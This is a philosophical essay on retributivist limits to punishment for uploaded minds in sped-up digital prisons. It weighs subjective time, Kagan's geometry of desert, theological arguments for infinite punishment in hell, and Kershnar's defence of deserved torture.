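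However, Mogensen (2023) argues in *Welfare and felt duration* that although it seems natural to weigh a pain by how long it lasts for the person in pain, no known account of subjective duration makes this plausible. Some birds and insects see flickering where people see a steady light, and the forum post *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* discusses the suggestion that time therefore passes more slowly for them. The case for counting subjective time is stronger for the uploaded prisoner than for the insect, because it rests on about 365,000 separate days and not on a feeling of slowness. Anyone persuaded by Mogensen to return to clock time still has to explain why the kidnapped person lost more than nine hours.

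What the prisoner loses is harder to settle. Thirty ordinary years in prison use up a large part of a human life, and the prisoner's children grow up in the meantime. A sped-up prisoner is out the same day, before the children have had much time to miss a parent. The kidnapping case counts against seeing the sentence as a gift, because the victim's extra centuries in a cell do not look like one. The argument for seeing it that way is that the prisoner would otherwise have lived only nine hours in that time, and life in a decent prison may be better than no life. Even if the sentence is not a gift, a sped-up year may take less from a person than an ordinary one. The common-unit argument shows that every subjective year counts, but it takes a further argument to show that each counts as much as a year in an ordinary prison.

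Murder also creates a problem for any unit based on what people would choose. Lewis observes that most prisoners serving life would not choose death instead. If most people would likewise prefer 1,000 years in prison to being murdered, the kind of survey Bambauer and Roth recommend would put the ceiling for murder above 1,000 years. Human lifespans have so far limited such answers. Lewis replies that people's actual choices are not always a good guide to their well-being, but Bennett doubts that anyone could measure the better-informed preferences Lewis would use instead. Anyone who uses *lex talionis* to rule out the 1,000-year sentence must therefore claim that it is worse for the murderer than death was for the victim, even if the murderer would choose it over death. That is plausible, since people may cling to life out of fear long after it has become bad for them, but it is disputable.

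### Loss of liberty as the measure

Many retributivists would reject experience as a measure because they think of imprisonment as a loss of liberty and of how it feels as a side issue. In *The Subjective Experience of Punishment*, Kolber (2009) argues against them by comparing two offenders who serve four years in identical prisons for the same crime. One lives in constant fear and distress, while the other finds prison merely unpleasant. Kolber concludes that the frightened prisoner receives the harsher punishment, though he does not recommend a shorter term. He also imagines a warden who adds a substance to the water supply that makes prisoners more anxious. The warden takes away no further liberty but clearly needs a justification, and a theory that ignores experience cannot explain why.

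Markel and Flanders (2010), in *Bentham on Stilts*, accept that prisoners' experiences vary but deny that this matters much to how a liberal democracy should design and justify its institutions of retributive punishment. Simons (2009), in *Retributivists Need Not and Should Not Endorse the Subjectivist Account of Punishment*, and Gray (2010), in *Punishment as Suffering*, also argue against Kolber.

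In *The Metric of Punishment Severity*, the legal philosopher Douglas Husak gives examples for and against measuring a punishment's severity by how the prisoner experiences it. A seven-foot prisoner in a six-foot-high cell seems to suffer a harsher punishment than a five-foot prisoner in an identical cell. But a prisoner who sleeps through much of a sentence does not seem to receive a lighter punishment. Husak thinks severity is probably partly subjective. He also suspects that it can't be measured on a single scale, because punishment expresses censure as well as imposing hardship, and nobody knows how to add the two together.

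This dispute matters less to the 1,000-year sentence than one might expect. Kolber's critics want courts to disregard differences in how people react to the same conditions. The speed of a digital prison is one of those conditions, since the court chooses it and it applies equally to calm and frightened prisoners. Over 1,000 subjective years, the state blocks 1,000 years' worth of a prisoner's decisions about where to go and what to do. A defender of the liberty measure could still insist on calendar time, but then switching a digital prisoner off for 30 calendar years, with no experience at all, would be a far heavier punishment than 1,000 subjective years awake in a cell.

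If severity consists only in lost liberty, however, a limit on severity cannot forbid amplified punishment, because making each day of a 30-year sentence more distressing does not make the sentence more severe. Kolber's warden example is a good reason not to measure severity by lost liberty alone.

### The standard case

On Lewis's scale, the 30-year sentence for murder is within the limit, and the 1,000-year sentence is 25 times the 40-year maximum. Endless punishment exceeds any finite harm, as long as each day harms the prisoner by at least some fixed amount. These results would hold even if the 40-year figure were wrong by a wide margin. The 1,000-year sentence also exceeds the old limit of a life for a life, since it is longer than twelve 80-year lifetimes.

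The limit on punishment is higher for a cruel murder than for a quick one, because the victim's suffering before death is part of the harm. In a case like Daniel Pelka's, though, the months of abuse would have to be 24 times as bad as the death for the limit to reach 1,000 years.

The limit applies to the total loss, which depends on both the number of years and how bad each one is. If a digital prison were so comfortable that a year in it was only 4% as great a loss to the prisoner as a year in an American prison, a 1,000-year sentence there would be just within the limit. But that sentence would have very little of the severity that presumably made the community want a long one. The limit also restricts amplified punishment. A thirty-year sentence reaches the limit once each year is a third worse than an ordinary prison year, even though a cap on the number of years alone would allow it.

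People who treat equality as a target might also object to the 30-year sentence. If 40 years equals a murder, 30 years is ten too few, so they could accept a cap of 40 years but oppose a cap of 30.

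## Deserved suffering as something good

Positive retributivists who treat equality with the crime as a target want a murderer to undergo all of the deserved punishment, and they count a shorter sentence as a failure of justice. They therefore have more reason than negative or limiting retributivists to welcome digital prisons. Krezolek, one of Daniel Pelka's killers, died with at least 27 years of his 30-year minimum still to serve. An uploaded prisoner could have served those years in about 14 minutes.

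Michael Moore has given this view its best-known modern defence. He starts from judgments about particular cases and looks for the principle that best explains them. He chooses cases in which the usual reasons for punishing are absent, to see whether any reason to punish remains.

Kant imagines an island people who decide to break up their society and scatter across the world while one convicted murderer is still in prison. Executing him would deter nobody, since there will soon be no society on the island, but Kant thought they must execute him before they leave. In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, a general has his hounds tear a small boy to pieces in front of the boy's mother. When asked what should be done, the gentle Alyosha says the general should be shot. The rapist on the tropical island is a similar case, for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Moore.

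If readers still want these people punished, Moore infers that they already take guilt to be a sufficient reason for punishment. A sceptic can reply that people do not stop thinking about deterrence just because a story excludes it. Experiments can help settle whether this is true.

Moore takes more seriously a suspicion he finds in Nietzsche, that the wish to punish grows out of resentment, fear and cruelty. He answers it by asking readers to imagine that they had committed the murder themselves. He hopes he would feel crushing guilt and think he deserved to suffer. Guilt is not a form of envy or sadism, so the suspicion does not apply to it, and Moore thinks it condescending to hold other people to a lower standard than oneself. This answers the charge of cruelty well but is less good as proof that the judgment is true, because guilt can be as mistaken as anger. Survivors of accidents,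 for example, often feel guilty about deaths they could not have prevented.

All these cases compare deserved punishment with no punishment at all. Alyosha wants the general shot but does not ask for a death that lasts 1,000 years. Moore's method can also be used to test excessive punishment. Suppose the rapist comes back from the island and serves his full deserved sentence, and a guard then proposes to keep him for another 970 years, which would help nobody. Most people who wanted him punished would probably see no reason to agree, and would think he had a serious complaint. If such reactions are evidence about desert, this reaction is evidence too.

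### How much the good of justice weighs

Moore holds that officials have a duty to punish the guilty because doing so achieves a good, justice. Rosebury, in *The Intrinsic Good of Justice*, points out that this good is supposed to exist as soon as the guilty person undergoes punishment, before the punishment has any effects.

Hart called the idea "a mysterious piece of moral alchemy" because it is supposed to turn a combination of two evils, wickedness and suffering, into a good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the value of suffering, like that of other things, can depend on its context. For example, satisfying a desire is normally good, but not if the desire is unjust. In the same way, suffering is normally bad but may not be if the sufferer deserves it.

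Rosebury recalls a religious believer's explanation that a crime makes the world sick and the fitting punishment makes it healthy again. He asks why making another person suffer wouldn't make the world sicker. In his view, calling the result "justice" dignifies the belief without supporting it. Moore can accept much of this, because he bases his retributivism on judgments about particular cases. The believer's metaphor also implies a limit on punishment, since the world needs no more of it once it is healthy again.

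How much a community should give up for this good is a further question. Rosebury sets out three possible answers:

- Justice outweighs any amount of happiness or suffering. He reads Kant this way.
- Justice matters only as a tie-breaker, when happiness and suffering are equally balanced.
- Justice can outweigh some suffering, but beyond a threshold the suffering matters more.

Almost all modern retributivists give the third answer. Rosebury believes Moore would too, since Moore says it is always relevant to ask what must be sacrificed for justice.

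The cost of ordinary prisons is a common reason for stopping short of the deserved sentence. A cheap digital prison would give a follower of Moore fewer reasons for leniency, and so an argument for giving murderers all the punishment they deserve. It would not support punishing them further, because punishment beyond what they deserve adds no justice.

### From a slope to a peak

The philosopher Shelly Kagan has worked out in unusual detail how the value of deserved suffering might rise and fall. *The Geometry of Desert* (Kagan 2005), a lecture that shares its title with his later book, starts with an explosion that injures two factory workers, Amos and Boris. There is only enough painkiller for one. If Boris caused the explosion through carelessness, most people would give the painkiller to Amos.

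Kagan first represents this judgment with a multiplier on each unit of a person's well-being. Amos, who is blameless, has a multiplier of 1, and Boris might have 0.8. Those he calls moderates never let the multiplier fall below zero, because they think nobody deserves to suffer. Retributivists allow negative multipliers for people who are vicious enough. If such a person becomes worse off, the world becomes better from the point of view of desert.

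A constant negative multiplier sets no limit on punishment. Suppose a murderer has a multiplier of −0.3 and each year in prison lowers their well-being by one unit. Thirty years would add 9 units of value, 1,000 years would add 300, and an unending sentence would add value without end. A community that believed only that the guilty should suffer, the more the better, could not object to any of these sentences. Kagan considers the multiplier too simple. In *The Geometry of Desert*, he replaces it with a mountain-shaped graph, on which value peaks when people have the level of well-being they deserve and falls when they have more or less.

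Kagan pictures the value of a person's well-being as a mountain that peaks at exactly the level the person deserves and falls away on both sides. A murderer's peak may lie at a level of suffering, and then both too little and too much punishment are worse than the deserved amount. Kagan accepts that even for vicious people, more suffering eventually becomes bad. Saul Smilansky quotes him as writing "enough is enough" in a review of *The Geometry of Desert* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

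Kagan usually measures how well a whole life goes, but he allows a version of the graph that measures the size of a punishment, which suits a single crime better. A simplified formula for that version is:

V = P − b × (D − x), if the sentence is too short

V = P − a × (x − D), if the sentence is too long

- V is the value of the outcome from the point of view of desert.
- P is its value at the peak.
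- D is the deserved sentence, in years.
- x is the actual sentence, in years.
- b is the value lost for each missing year.
- a is the value lost for each extra year.

### Overshooting by 970 years

Suppose, for illustration, that the murderer in the standard case deserves 30 years, and that a punishment loses value a for each year above the deserved sentence and b for each year below it. A sentence of 1,000 subjective years is 970 years too long, so it loses 970a. Letting the murderer go free falls 30 years short, so it loses 30b. The long sentence is therefore worse than no punishment unless b is more than about 32.3 times a (970 ÷ 30).

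The table gives the loss of value compared with the deserved sentence when each extra year counts as 1.

| Sentence | Missing year counts as 1 | Missing year counts as 10 | Missing year counts as 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 300 | 1,200 |
| 30 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 years | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1,000 years | 970 | 970 | 970 |

The long sentence does better than impunity only in the last column. The 30-year sentence does better than both in every column, and would with any slopes, as long as extra years are bad at all. The loss from an unending sentence grows without limit, so no finite ratio between the slopes could make such a sentence better than letting the murderer go.

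The formula also gives the longest sentence that is no worse than impunity, which is D × (1 + b/a). With equal slopes this is 60 years, and if missing years count ten times as much as excess years it is 330. The formula applies to amplified punishment too, if x measures total punishment in ordinary prison years. A 30-year sentence in which every day is twice as bad then counts as 60 years, so with equal slopes, imposing it would be exactly as bad as imposing nothing.

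A cap that is slightly too low would still be much better than a 1,000-year sentence. If murder deserves 40 years and the cap is 30, the murderer escapes ten deserved years, while a 1,000-year sentence would add 960 undeserved ones. The capped sentence is therefore better unless a missing year matters more than 96 times as much as an extra one. A positive retributivist could fairly object to losing the ten years, but that objection supports raising the cap to 40 years.

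These results depend on D. For a community that thinks murder deserves 700 years, the 1,000-year sentence overshoots by only 300 years, while a 30-year cap falls short by 670. If the slopes are equal, that community should prefer the long sentence to the capped one. On Kagan's picture, suffering beyond any finite peak makes the outcome worse, but the picture does not determine where the peak for murder is.

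### Which mistake is worse

Hurka (2014), in *The Geometry of Desert, by Shelly Kagan*, explains that on Kagan's preferred view the two slopes differ in steepness depending on a person's character. It is worse if very virtuous people get less happiness than they deserve than if they get more. It is worse if vicious people suffer too little than if they suffer too much, and if they are very vicious, suffering more than they deserve is hardly bad. Kagan calls this "bell motion", because the mountains tilt like a swinging bell as one moves along the graph.

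This part of Kagan's theory is the most awkward for anyone using it to defend a cap. If each year short of the deserved 30 loses 1 unit of value and each year beyond it loses only 0.02, the 1,000-year sentence loses 19.4 units and impunity loses 30. The long sentence would then be better than letting the murderer go, and worse than the deserved 30 years, though not by much. If extra years did not count as bad at all, desert would give no reason for or against them.

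Hurka expects many people to hold the opposite view, that punishing even a bad person too much is a greater injustice than punishing that person too little. Kagan might answer that they are really responding to the badness of suffering as such, but Hurka thinks many would still hold the view purely as one about justice. A retributivist community may therefore deny that all suffering is bad and still agree that punishing too much is the worse injustice.

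There is a good reason to side with Hurka. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a court that punishes too harshly wrongs the offender, almost as it would wrong an innocent person by punishing them. It is hard to name anyone whom a lenient court wrongs. The encyclopedia's 2014 text treats the idea that leniency wrongs the victim as a confusion of retribution with vengeance, since retribution concerns what the offender deserves. Retributivists can also tolerate plea bargaining, which depends on punishing some offenders less than they deserve, more easily than they can tolerate deliberately excessive punishment.

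Straight slopes may also make the long sentence look better than it is. Kagan is drawn to the view that the slopes steepen with distance from the peak, so that each further year of error matters more than the last. If the loss grew with the square of the distance, the long sentence would lose 940,900 units for every 900 lost by impunity, and the ratio needed to justify it would rise from 32 to over 1,000.

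In *Explaining the Geometry of Desert*, Feit and Kershnar (2004) draw a less symmetrical curve. Undeserved extra suffering keeps making things worse, probably without tailing off, while the loss from leaving a wrongdoer too well off does tail off. Kershnar defends deserved torture in other work, so a theorist can accept very harsh methods and still think that excess is bad without limit. Feit and Kershnar also think that the value of a wrongdoer's situation is negative even at its peak, because an empty world would be better than one containing only people who deserve to suffer. On this view deserved punishment is only the least bad outcome, which makes Hart's complaint about alchemy much less troubling.

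Smilansky doubts that a little punishment is always better than none. After the Second World War, West German courts gave very light sentences to many people who were deeply involved in Nazi crimes. He thinks such a "mockery of desert" may be worse than openly leaving the crimes unpunished, partly because a light sentence lets the criminal feel that the matter is settled. A community that believed murder deserves 1,000 years could make the same complaint about a 30-year cap. The complaint has much less force if the cap is near what the community thinks murderers deserve, and it doesn't support punishing people more than they deserve.

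A different problem arises if desert is only a quantity of value for the community to maximise, as it is for Kagan. Suppose that a court could frighten 33 fugitive murderers into surrendering by giving one captured murderer 1,000 years, and that all 34 deserve 30 years. If the fugitives then served their deserved sentences, with equal slopes they would add 990 units of value, while the captured murderer's excess would subtract only 970. Under the formula, the court should therefore impose the long sentence. Retributivists who accept the ban on excess can refuse, because they think the court would wrong the captured murderer whatever happened to the total. That ban therefore supports a cap more firmly than the shape of the mountain alone does.

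### Desert without proportion

So far, D has meant the sentence proportionate to the crime. Metz and Metz (2022), in *How Much Punishment Is Deserved?*, argue that a believer in desert need not accept proportionality. They are not desert theorists, but they think that giving up proportionality would make desert theory more attractive. If they are right, a community could reject proportionality and still be retributivist, and the argument against the 1,000-year sentence might fail.

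The usual formula, which they want to replace, multiplies how wrong an act was by how culpable the offender was. They do not think a ranking of crimes alone could replace it. Suppose murder scores 2,000 and a home burglary with a toy gun scores 350. A code that gave 30 years for the murder and 29 for the burglary would rank them correctly, but the burglary is only about a sixth as serious, so about five years seems more just. Both of their alternatives therefore start from the proportionate penalty and then depart from it.

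Under the "(lower) range view", a judge reduces the proportionate penalty to within a range, for example between a half and three-quarters of its size. If 30 years is proportionate for murder, the range is 15 to 22.5 years. The judge chooses a sentence within that range by considering harm to people who do not deserve it, such as the murderer's family.

Under the "asymptotic view", penalties are proportionate up to a certain level of seriousness, and after that each increase in seriousness adds less to the penalty. For example, a serious assault gets the full proportionate penalty of 1,000 units. Torture gets 1,200 instead of the proportionate 1,750, and murder, which is worse still, gets 1,375.

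Neither view permits 1,000 years for a murder whose proportionate penalty is 30 years, because neither goes above the proportionate penalty. Metz and Metz accept that someone could propose a range above it, but they find no substantial motivation for one. One of them would still take such a range seriously for trivial crimes. A 1,000-year sentence would be permitted only if the proportionate penalty were at least that long. For example, a community that thought 2,000 years proportionate for murder could halve that figure, as the range view allows, and still impose 1,000.

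Digital prisons would also weaken one of their reasons for giving up proportionality. They argue that a just penalty must be possible to carry out, and that someone who kills tens of thousands with a single bomb would die long before receiving a proportionate punishment. A digital prisoner might live long enough to receive it, but their objection that some proportionate penalties are barbaric would remain.

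## Wrongs said to deserve unending suffering

Unending punishment exceeds any finite ceiling, so a retributivist who accepts the ban on excess can defend it only by arguing that for some wrongs there is no finite ceiling. Christian theologians have argued this about hell for centuries. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hell*, the traditional doctrine is that the damned suffer consciously and permanently as punishment for their sins. Its leading defenders thought this punishment was proportionate.

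### A wrong against an infinite being

The encyclopedia sets out the central argument, which depends on the status of the victim:

1. Other things being equal, a crime is more serious the higher the status of its victim.
2. God's status is infinitely high.
3. Every sin is a crime against God.
4. So every sin is infinitely serious.
5. The more serious a crime is, the more serious its punishment should be.
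6. So every sin should receive an infinitely serious punishment.

The first step fits some ordinary judgments, such as that killing a person is worse than killing a neighbour's dog. The third is less obvious, since a pickpocket may never have heard of God. Defenders reply that someone who harms an infant also wrongs the infant's mother, and that every person is similarly precious to God.

In *Cur Deus Homo*, a dialogue from about 1100, Anselm asks his companion Boso to imagine that God has forbidden him to look in a certain direction. Boso admits that he could not rightly look even to save the whole universe, or infinitely many universes, from destruction. Anselm replies that a sinner must repay something greater than whatever ought to have prevented the sin, and given Boso's answers, nothing in creation is great enough.

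The eighteenth-century American preacher Jonathan Edwards argues in *The Justice of God in the Damnation of Sinners* that a crime is worse the stronger the obligation it breaks, and that people owe God infinite love, honour and obedience. He concludes that a sin against God is infinitely wrong and that unending punishment is exactly proportionate to it. He uses geometry to explain why this includes small sins. An infinitely long line with no breadth has no area, but with any breadth at all it is larger than every finite figure. In his view, even a trivial sin is infinite in one dimension because it offends God.

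Nozick's formula r × H, which multiplies responsibility by the size of the wrong, gives the same result. If H is infinite, the product is infinite for any responsibility above zero.

Thomas Aquinas, writing in the thirteenth century, accepted that a wrong is more serious when the person wronged has a higher rank. In a passage reproduced by the podcast Pints with Aquinas, the argument is that striking a person in authority deserves more punishment than striking anyone else, and that God's majesty is infinite. But in *The Summa Theologica* (1947 edition), Aquinas limits how much punishment follows from this by dividing a sin into two parts. The sinner turns away from God, an infinite good, and so deserves the infinite loss of that good. The sinner also turns towards something finite, such as money, and deserves only finite pain for that. Lesser sins, such as being too fond of a possession without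 rejecting God for it, deserve only temporary punishment.

Aquinas also argues that punishment should match the severity of a wrong and need not match its duration. A murder may take only a moment, he notes, yet courts imprison or banish murderers for life. This answers the weak objection to hell that a short sin cannot deserve a long punishment.

### The objection from proportion

A better objection compares the total punishment with the total wrong. Kershnar argues in *The Injustice of Hell* that no human being deserves hell, even though he defends deserved torture elsewhere. He argues that people cannot do infinite harm, or at least are not responsible for it, and that they do not have infinitely bad characters, so neither their acts nor their characters can make them deserve infinite punishment. The objection also has a long history outside Christianity. Effingham (2024), in *Would God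 Really Send Me to Hell for Stealing a Wispa Bar?*, finds a very similar one in the Islamic theologians Ibn Taymiyya and Ibn Qayyim al-Jawziyya.

*Hell and the God of Justice* (Adams 1975) is one of the best-known modern cases against the doctrine. The hell Marilyn McCord Adams opposes is one of everlasting torment and total unhappiness, with no hope of escape, which God imposes for what people did before the day of judgment. Effingham cites her for two objections to the status argument. The first is that it is unreasonable to punish people for breaking commands they have never heard of or have good reason to think fictional. The second is that few people now believe hurting a prince is worse in itself than hurting a commoner. Effingham explains modern states' heavier punishment of attacks on presidents as a way to deter assassination and protect democracy, which does not carry over to God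 because no thief puts God in danger.

Adams later added, according to *Eternal Hell and Impaired Agency*, that people's choices are too finite and unsophisticated for them to be morally responsible for rejecting God. Her argument works best as a claim about what people are responsible for, not as a plea for a reduced sentence, since half of an infinite punishment is still infinite. A thief who has no idea what it would mean to offend an infinite being may be fully responsible for the theft but not at all responsible for the infinite part of the offence.

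Effingham thinks that defenders of hell can answer the first two objections. Criminal courts hear statements from a murder victim's family, and the family's grief can add to the sentence. If God loves everyone, every crime grieves God, whether or not the criminal believes in God. Defenders can also argue that the victim's moral character, rather than rank, makes a wrong worse. It seems worse to steal £100,000 from a hard-working doctor who volunteers for charities than from a dishonest politician who would have squandered it. Since God is infinitely good, a wrong against God might deserve infinite punishment.

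The problem with this repaired argument is that punishment can rise with the victim's goodness without ever passing a fixed limit. Effingham suggests that urinating on a church might deserve a fine of £25, or £35 if a busload of nuns is watching. The fine might be a little higher if the passengers were saints, but however holy they were, the offender would not deserve to lose a hand.

The encyclopedia's version has the same gap between its last two steps. Step 6 makes a cardinal claim that does not follow from the ordinal claim in step 5, because an infinitely serious crime could deserve more punishment than every other crime and still deserve a finite amount. Edwards closes the gap by insisting on strict proportion at every level of seriousness. The gap remains on Metz and Metz's asymptotic view, on which each increase in seriousness eventually adds less to the penalty. A defender of hell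 therefore has to reject that view, and for some reason other than wanting an infinite result.

The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig objects that hell gives everyone the same punishment, although some sins are worse than others. This objection is easier to answer, since one endless punishment can be much harsher than another. A community could therefore respect ordinal proportionality while punishing every sinner forever.

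### Sinning without end

According to the continuing-sin argument, the damned go on sinning in hell and each new sin extends their stay, so no single wrong has to be infinite. Himma (2003) explains in *Eternally incorrigible* that people who make this argument concede the main point of the proportionality objection, which is that what people do on earth does not deserve an eternity in hell.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that a prisoner deserves D years for the original crime and that in each year of imprisonment they commit wrongs deserving s further years. If s is less than 1, the total time served is:

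T = D ÷ (1 − s)

Suppose a murderer deserves 30 years, and offences committed while serving the sentence add s years for every year served. If s is 0.5, the murderer will serve 60 years. If s is 0.9, the total is 300 years, and if s is 0.97, it is 1,000. Even the second sentence in the standard case could therefore be proportionate to a murder and a thousand years of further offences. If s is 1 or more, the sentence never ends.

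In a secure prison, s is unlikely to be anywhere near 1. Someone alone in a cell can curse the guards and hate the judge, but a year of that does not deserve a year in prison on any ordinary scale. The argument has more force in theology, where the damned hate God and hatred of God may be infinitely grave. But it then relies on the status argument's premise, which it was supposed to avoid.

The argument also requires that the prisoner be free to stop offending. On Lewis's formula, an offence the prisoner cannot help committing has no seriousness, because the prisoner has no control over it. Some theologians hold that the damned have lost the ability to choose what is good. If God took that ability away, God would be extending their sentences for conduct that God had made unavoidable. The encyclopedia suggests that removing the ability could itself be part of a just punishment. Even if it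 could, the sins that followed would not justify further punishment.

But a prisoner who is free to stop offending may do so. If a prisoner has a 1% chance of repenting each year, the chance of holding out for 1,000 years is about one in 23,000, and the chance of holding out for ever is zero. Defenders can reply that characters harden, so the chance of repentance keeps shrinking and some prisoners never change. That is possible, but nobody could know at sentencing that a particular prisoner would never change. The most a court could justly do is impose the sentence for the original crime and hold a new trial for each new offence.

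The hardest condition to meet for a digital prisoner is that the jailer must not be responsible for the further wrongs. A prison that runs a mind on its own computers controls everything the mind perceives, and might be able to edit its temper or memories. It could make a prisoner defiant and then punish the defiance. It could get much the same result without editing, by keeping the prisoner in isolation until they became violent. A longer sentence would be deserved only if the prisoner had a real chance to behave well and chose not to. A community that accepted all these conditions could also accept a cap on the punishment for each offence, since the argument does not imply that one offence deserves more than a finite amount.

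Another version needs no new offences. *The fairness of Hell* compares the damned to prisoners who are refused parole because they do not repent, and argues that people who remain defiant for ever never discharge their debt. Aquinas similarly thought that the debt of punishment lasts as long as the disorder that the sin caused. But a parole board that refuses release leaves the sentence at its original length, so the comparison supports endless punishment only if the original sentence had no end. An English life sentence would have no end for a prisoner who never died. Someone who thinks that murder deserves 30 years in prison could hold an unrepentant murderer for all 30, but would then have to release them.

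### Evil beyond payment

A secular community might reach a similar conclusion by holding that some people are so evil that no punishment could be enough. If this means only that punishment cannot undo what they did, it gives no reason to punish them forever, because an unending sentence cannot undo it either. Unending punishment would be justified only if the offender deserved an infinite amount of it.

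Kershnar's two points apply here. The organiser of a genocide causes an enormous but finite amount of harm. At Lewis's 40 years for each murder, someone responsible for a million deaths would deserve 40 million years, which is still a finite sentence. Effingham remarks that even Vlad the Impaler, the fifteenth-century prince notorious for his cruelty, must have served his time after 26 million years. The murderer in the standard case killed one person and so would deserve 40 years by Lewis's measure. Appealing to character doesn't help much either, because it is hard to see how a few decades of human life could make someone's character infinitely bad.

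Digital minds could weaken the point about harm, because a criminal who set another mind running in torment that no one could stop might cause harm without limit. Requiring punishment to equal the crime would then set no finite maximum for that criminal, though it would still set one for murderers.

A secular retributivist could also claim that every human life has infinite worth, so even one murder is infinitely serious. But the murderer's life would also have infinite worth, so losing it would fully match the crime. Kant and Hegel reached roughly this conclusion. The claim would also make it hard to say that a genocide deserves more punishment than a single murder. Aquinas saw this difficulty and argued that if sins deserved infinitely severe punishments, all mortal sins would deserve the same punishment, because one infinite is not greater than another.

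### Endless time and finite suffering

A punishment that never ends does not have to add up to infinite suffering. Suppose that a prison makes each year half as bad as the year before, and that the first year counts as 1 unit of suffering. The total after n years is:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹

After ten years the total is about 1.998. It keeps rising but never reaches 2, so a prisoner who stays forever suffers less than twice as much as in the first year alone. If the first year is as bad as 15 years in an ordinary prison, the unending sentence is no worse than 30 ordinary years and would stay within a 30-year ceiling. The 1,000-year sentence in the standard case would be far above that ceiling.

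Unending suffering adds up to a finite total only if it fades quickly enough. If the second year is half as bad as the first, the third a third as bad, the fourth a quarter as bad and so on, the suffering dwindles towards nothing, but the total eventually passes any limit. If the first year is as bad as one ordinary prison year, the total would reach the equivalent of 30 ordinary prison years after about six trillion years.

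Endless suffering can have a finite total if it fades quickly enough, but this does not help defend the traditional hell. Adams describes a torment that is everlasting and total, and does not suggest that it fades. Aquinas calls the pain of the damned finite, but he means its severity, and even a mild pain that stays constant forever adds up to more than any finite amount. The possibility of fading matters more for drafting a cap on punishment. A limit on years would forbid an endless sentence whose suffering fades, even if it were quite mild overall, whereas a limit on total suffering could allow it.

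Even a wrong that deserves infinite punishment may not require endless suffering. Some Christians believe that God finally destroys the damned. *“Refuting the (Astrophysicist) Critics” Series Links* (2023), from Rethinking Hell, a group that holds this view, replies to the astrophysicist Jason Lisle, who argued that treason against an infinitely holy God must receive an infinite punishment. It replies that ceasing to exist for ever would be an infinite punishment, and that even Edwards acknowledged this. Many people consider execution a more serious penalty than life imprisonment. A community that held the infinite premise and was willing to delete a digital murderer could therefore accept a strict limit on suffering. Its neighbours might object to the deletion for reasons other than suffering.

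Endless punishment is also hard to reconcile with the belief that justice is the guilty getting what they deserve. Biola University's *Do the Damned Receive Their Just Desert* includes a question raising the objection that the wicked in hell never receive their due, because an infinite amount of punishment remains whether they have served 30 years or 1,000. Kagan's mountain would have no peak for such a person, only an endless slope. Defenders could reply that the damned deserve a permanent condition, which begins at once, and not a quantity of punishment that somebody has to finish delivering. That seems reasonable, but permanent exclusion from a community is also a permanent condition, and it need not involve torment.

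### From God's court to human courts

Edwards and Aquinas did not give human judges the powers they ascribed to God. Edwards, commenting on a Bible verse about one person sinning against another, says the judge will impose a finite punishment, "such as finite judges can inflict". Paths of Love's *The Purposes of Punishment according to Thomas Aquinas* collects passages in which Aquinas says that mortal sinners deserve eternal death in God's judgment, but that punishments in this life are more medicinal than retributive. In another passage there, a fair-minded person inflicts no more pain than is needed to restrain wrongdoing. On human courts, then, Aquinas comes close to a limiting retributivist who stops at the least punishment that serves the court's other aims, even though Aquinas believes the offender deserves hell.

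In *Of God and His Creatures*, a translation of his *Summa contra Gentiles*, Aquinas also defends hell by arguing that someone who gives up an eternal good for a passing pleasure would have chosen to enjoy that pleasure for ever, given the chance. He concludes that God may punish the sinner as though the sin had gone on for eternity. But he adds that God sees people's hearts, while human beings see only their outward acts. Only God could therefore punish on this basis, since a court cannot know what a murderer would have wanted for all eternity.

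Human courts also deal with a different victim, since a murder conviction concerns a wrong done to a finite person. A court could punish the offence against God as well, but the status argument applies to other sins too. If every sin is infinitely serious, as in the encyclopedia's version, a court that followed the argument would have to impose unending punishment for stealing a chocolate bar, which is the point of Effingham's title. Aquinas's exception for lesser sins would spare some offenders, but hardly everyone except murderers. A community that jails thieves for five years and wants to torment murderers for ever is therefore relying on something other than the status argument.

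Some of the theology also applies to digital minds. Aquinas compares hell to perpetual banishment, in which a state permanently removes an offender from its society, however brief the crime. A community of digital minds could likewise send a murderer to live permanently in a separate and decent simulated world, and this would be consistent with the case for a limit on suffering.

A theocracy might answer that its courts act on God's behalf and may impose whatever punishment God would. It would have to show that God had delegated this power, and many religious codes restrict their own judges. It would also have to explain why human courts need to use the power, because if God will punish the murderer for ever, a cap on human sentences lets nobody escape what they deserve. Believers in hell may therefore find a cap easier to accept than secular retributivists do, who expect no punishment after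 death.

A community that believes murder is infinitely grave, and that its courts have the authority to punish it as such, can reject a cap based on proportion without contradicting itself. On its view, 30 years and 1,000 years are both too short, and only unending punishment is proportionate. Effingham accepts that a defender of hell can consistently say that God's goodness is beyond human understanding, and that deserved punishment becomes infinite somewhere past the point where human intuitions stop being reliable. But Effingham thinks the evidence is against it, since deserved punishment levels off in every case that people can judge. Neighbours can cite this evidence to the community or question the authority of its courts. If neither persuades the community, they will need an objection to endless torment that does not depend on how much a murderer deserves.

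## Whether the bar on cruelty comes from desert

Most people who believe in retribution also reject torture as a punishment. If that objection follows from desert, every consistent retributivist has a reason to reject the worst digital punishments, whatever the crime. If it has another source, a community could be retributivist and still accept torture.

Torture is a better test than murder, because a proportionate sentence for murder need not involve any torment. Suppose someone uploads a kidnapped person and keeps them for ten months in pain so intense that they cannot think. The torturer is fully responsible and has the worst motives. The court proposes to upload the torturer and inflict the same pain for ten months.

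This amplified punishment exactly equals the crime. Lewis's formula permits it, because harm, risk, control and motive all count in full. On Kagan's account, it could lie at the peak of the mountain, where the offender gets exactly what they deserve. Proportionality allows all ten months, though it would forbid an eleventh.

Kershnar, in *Desert, Retribution, and Torture* (2001), defends retributivism and then uses it to justify very harsh punishments, including torture. His argument for torture has three steps:

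1. An amount of punishment is justified if and only if the offender deserves it and nothing overrides that desert.
2. Some offenders, such as certain multiple murderers and people who add other serious violence to a murder, deserve an amount that must involve torture.
3. Nothing overrides their desert.

For the third step, Kershnar rejects both moral and practical objections. The moral objections include that torture is brutal, that it fails to treat people as ends, and that most people find it repugnant. The practical ones include the bad effects of making torture an institution, the risk of bias, and the difficulty of measuring harm accurately.

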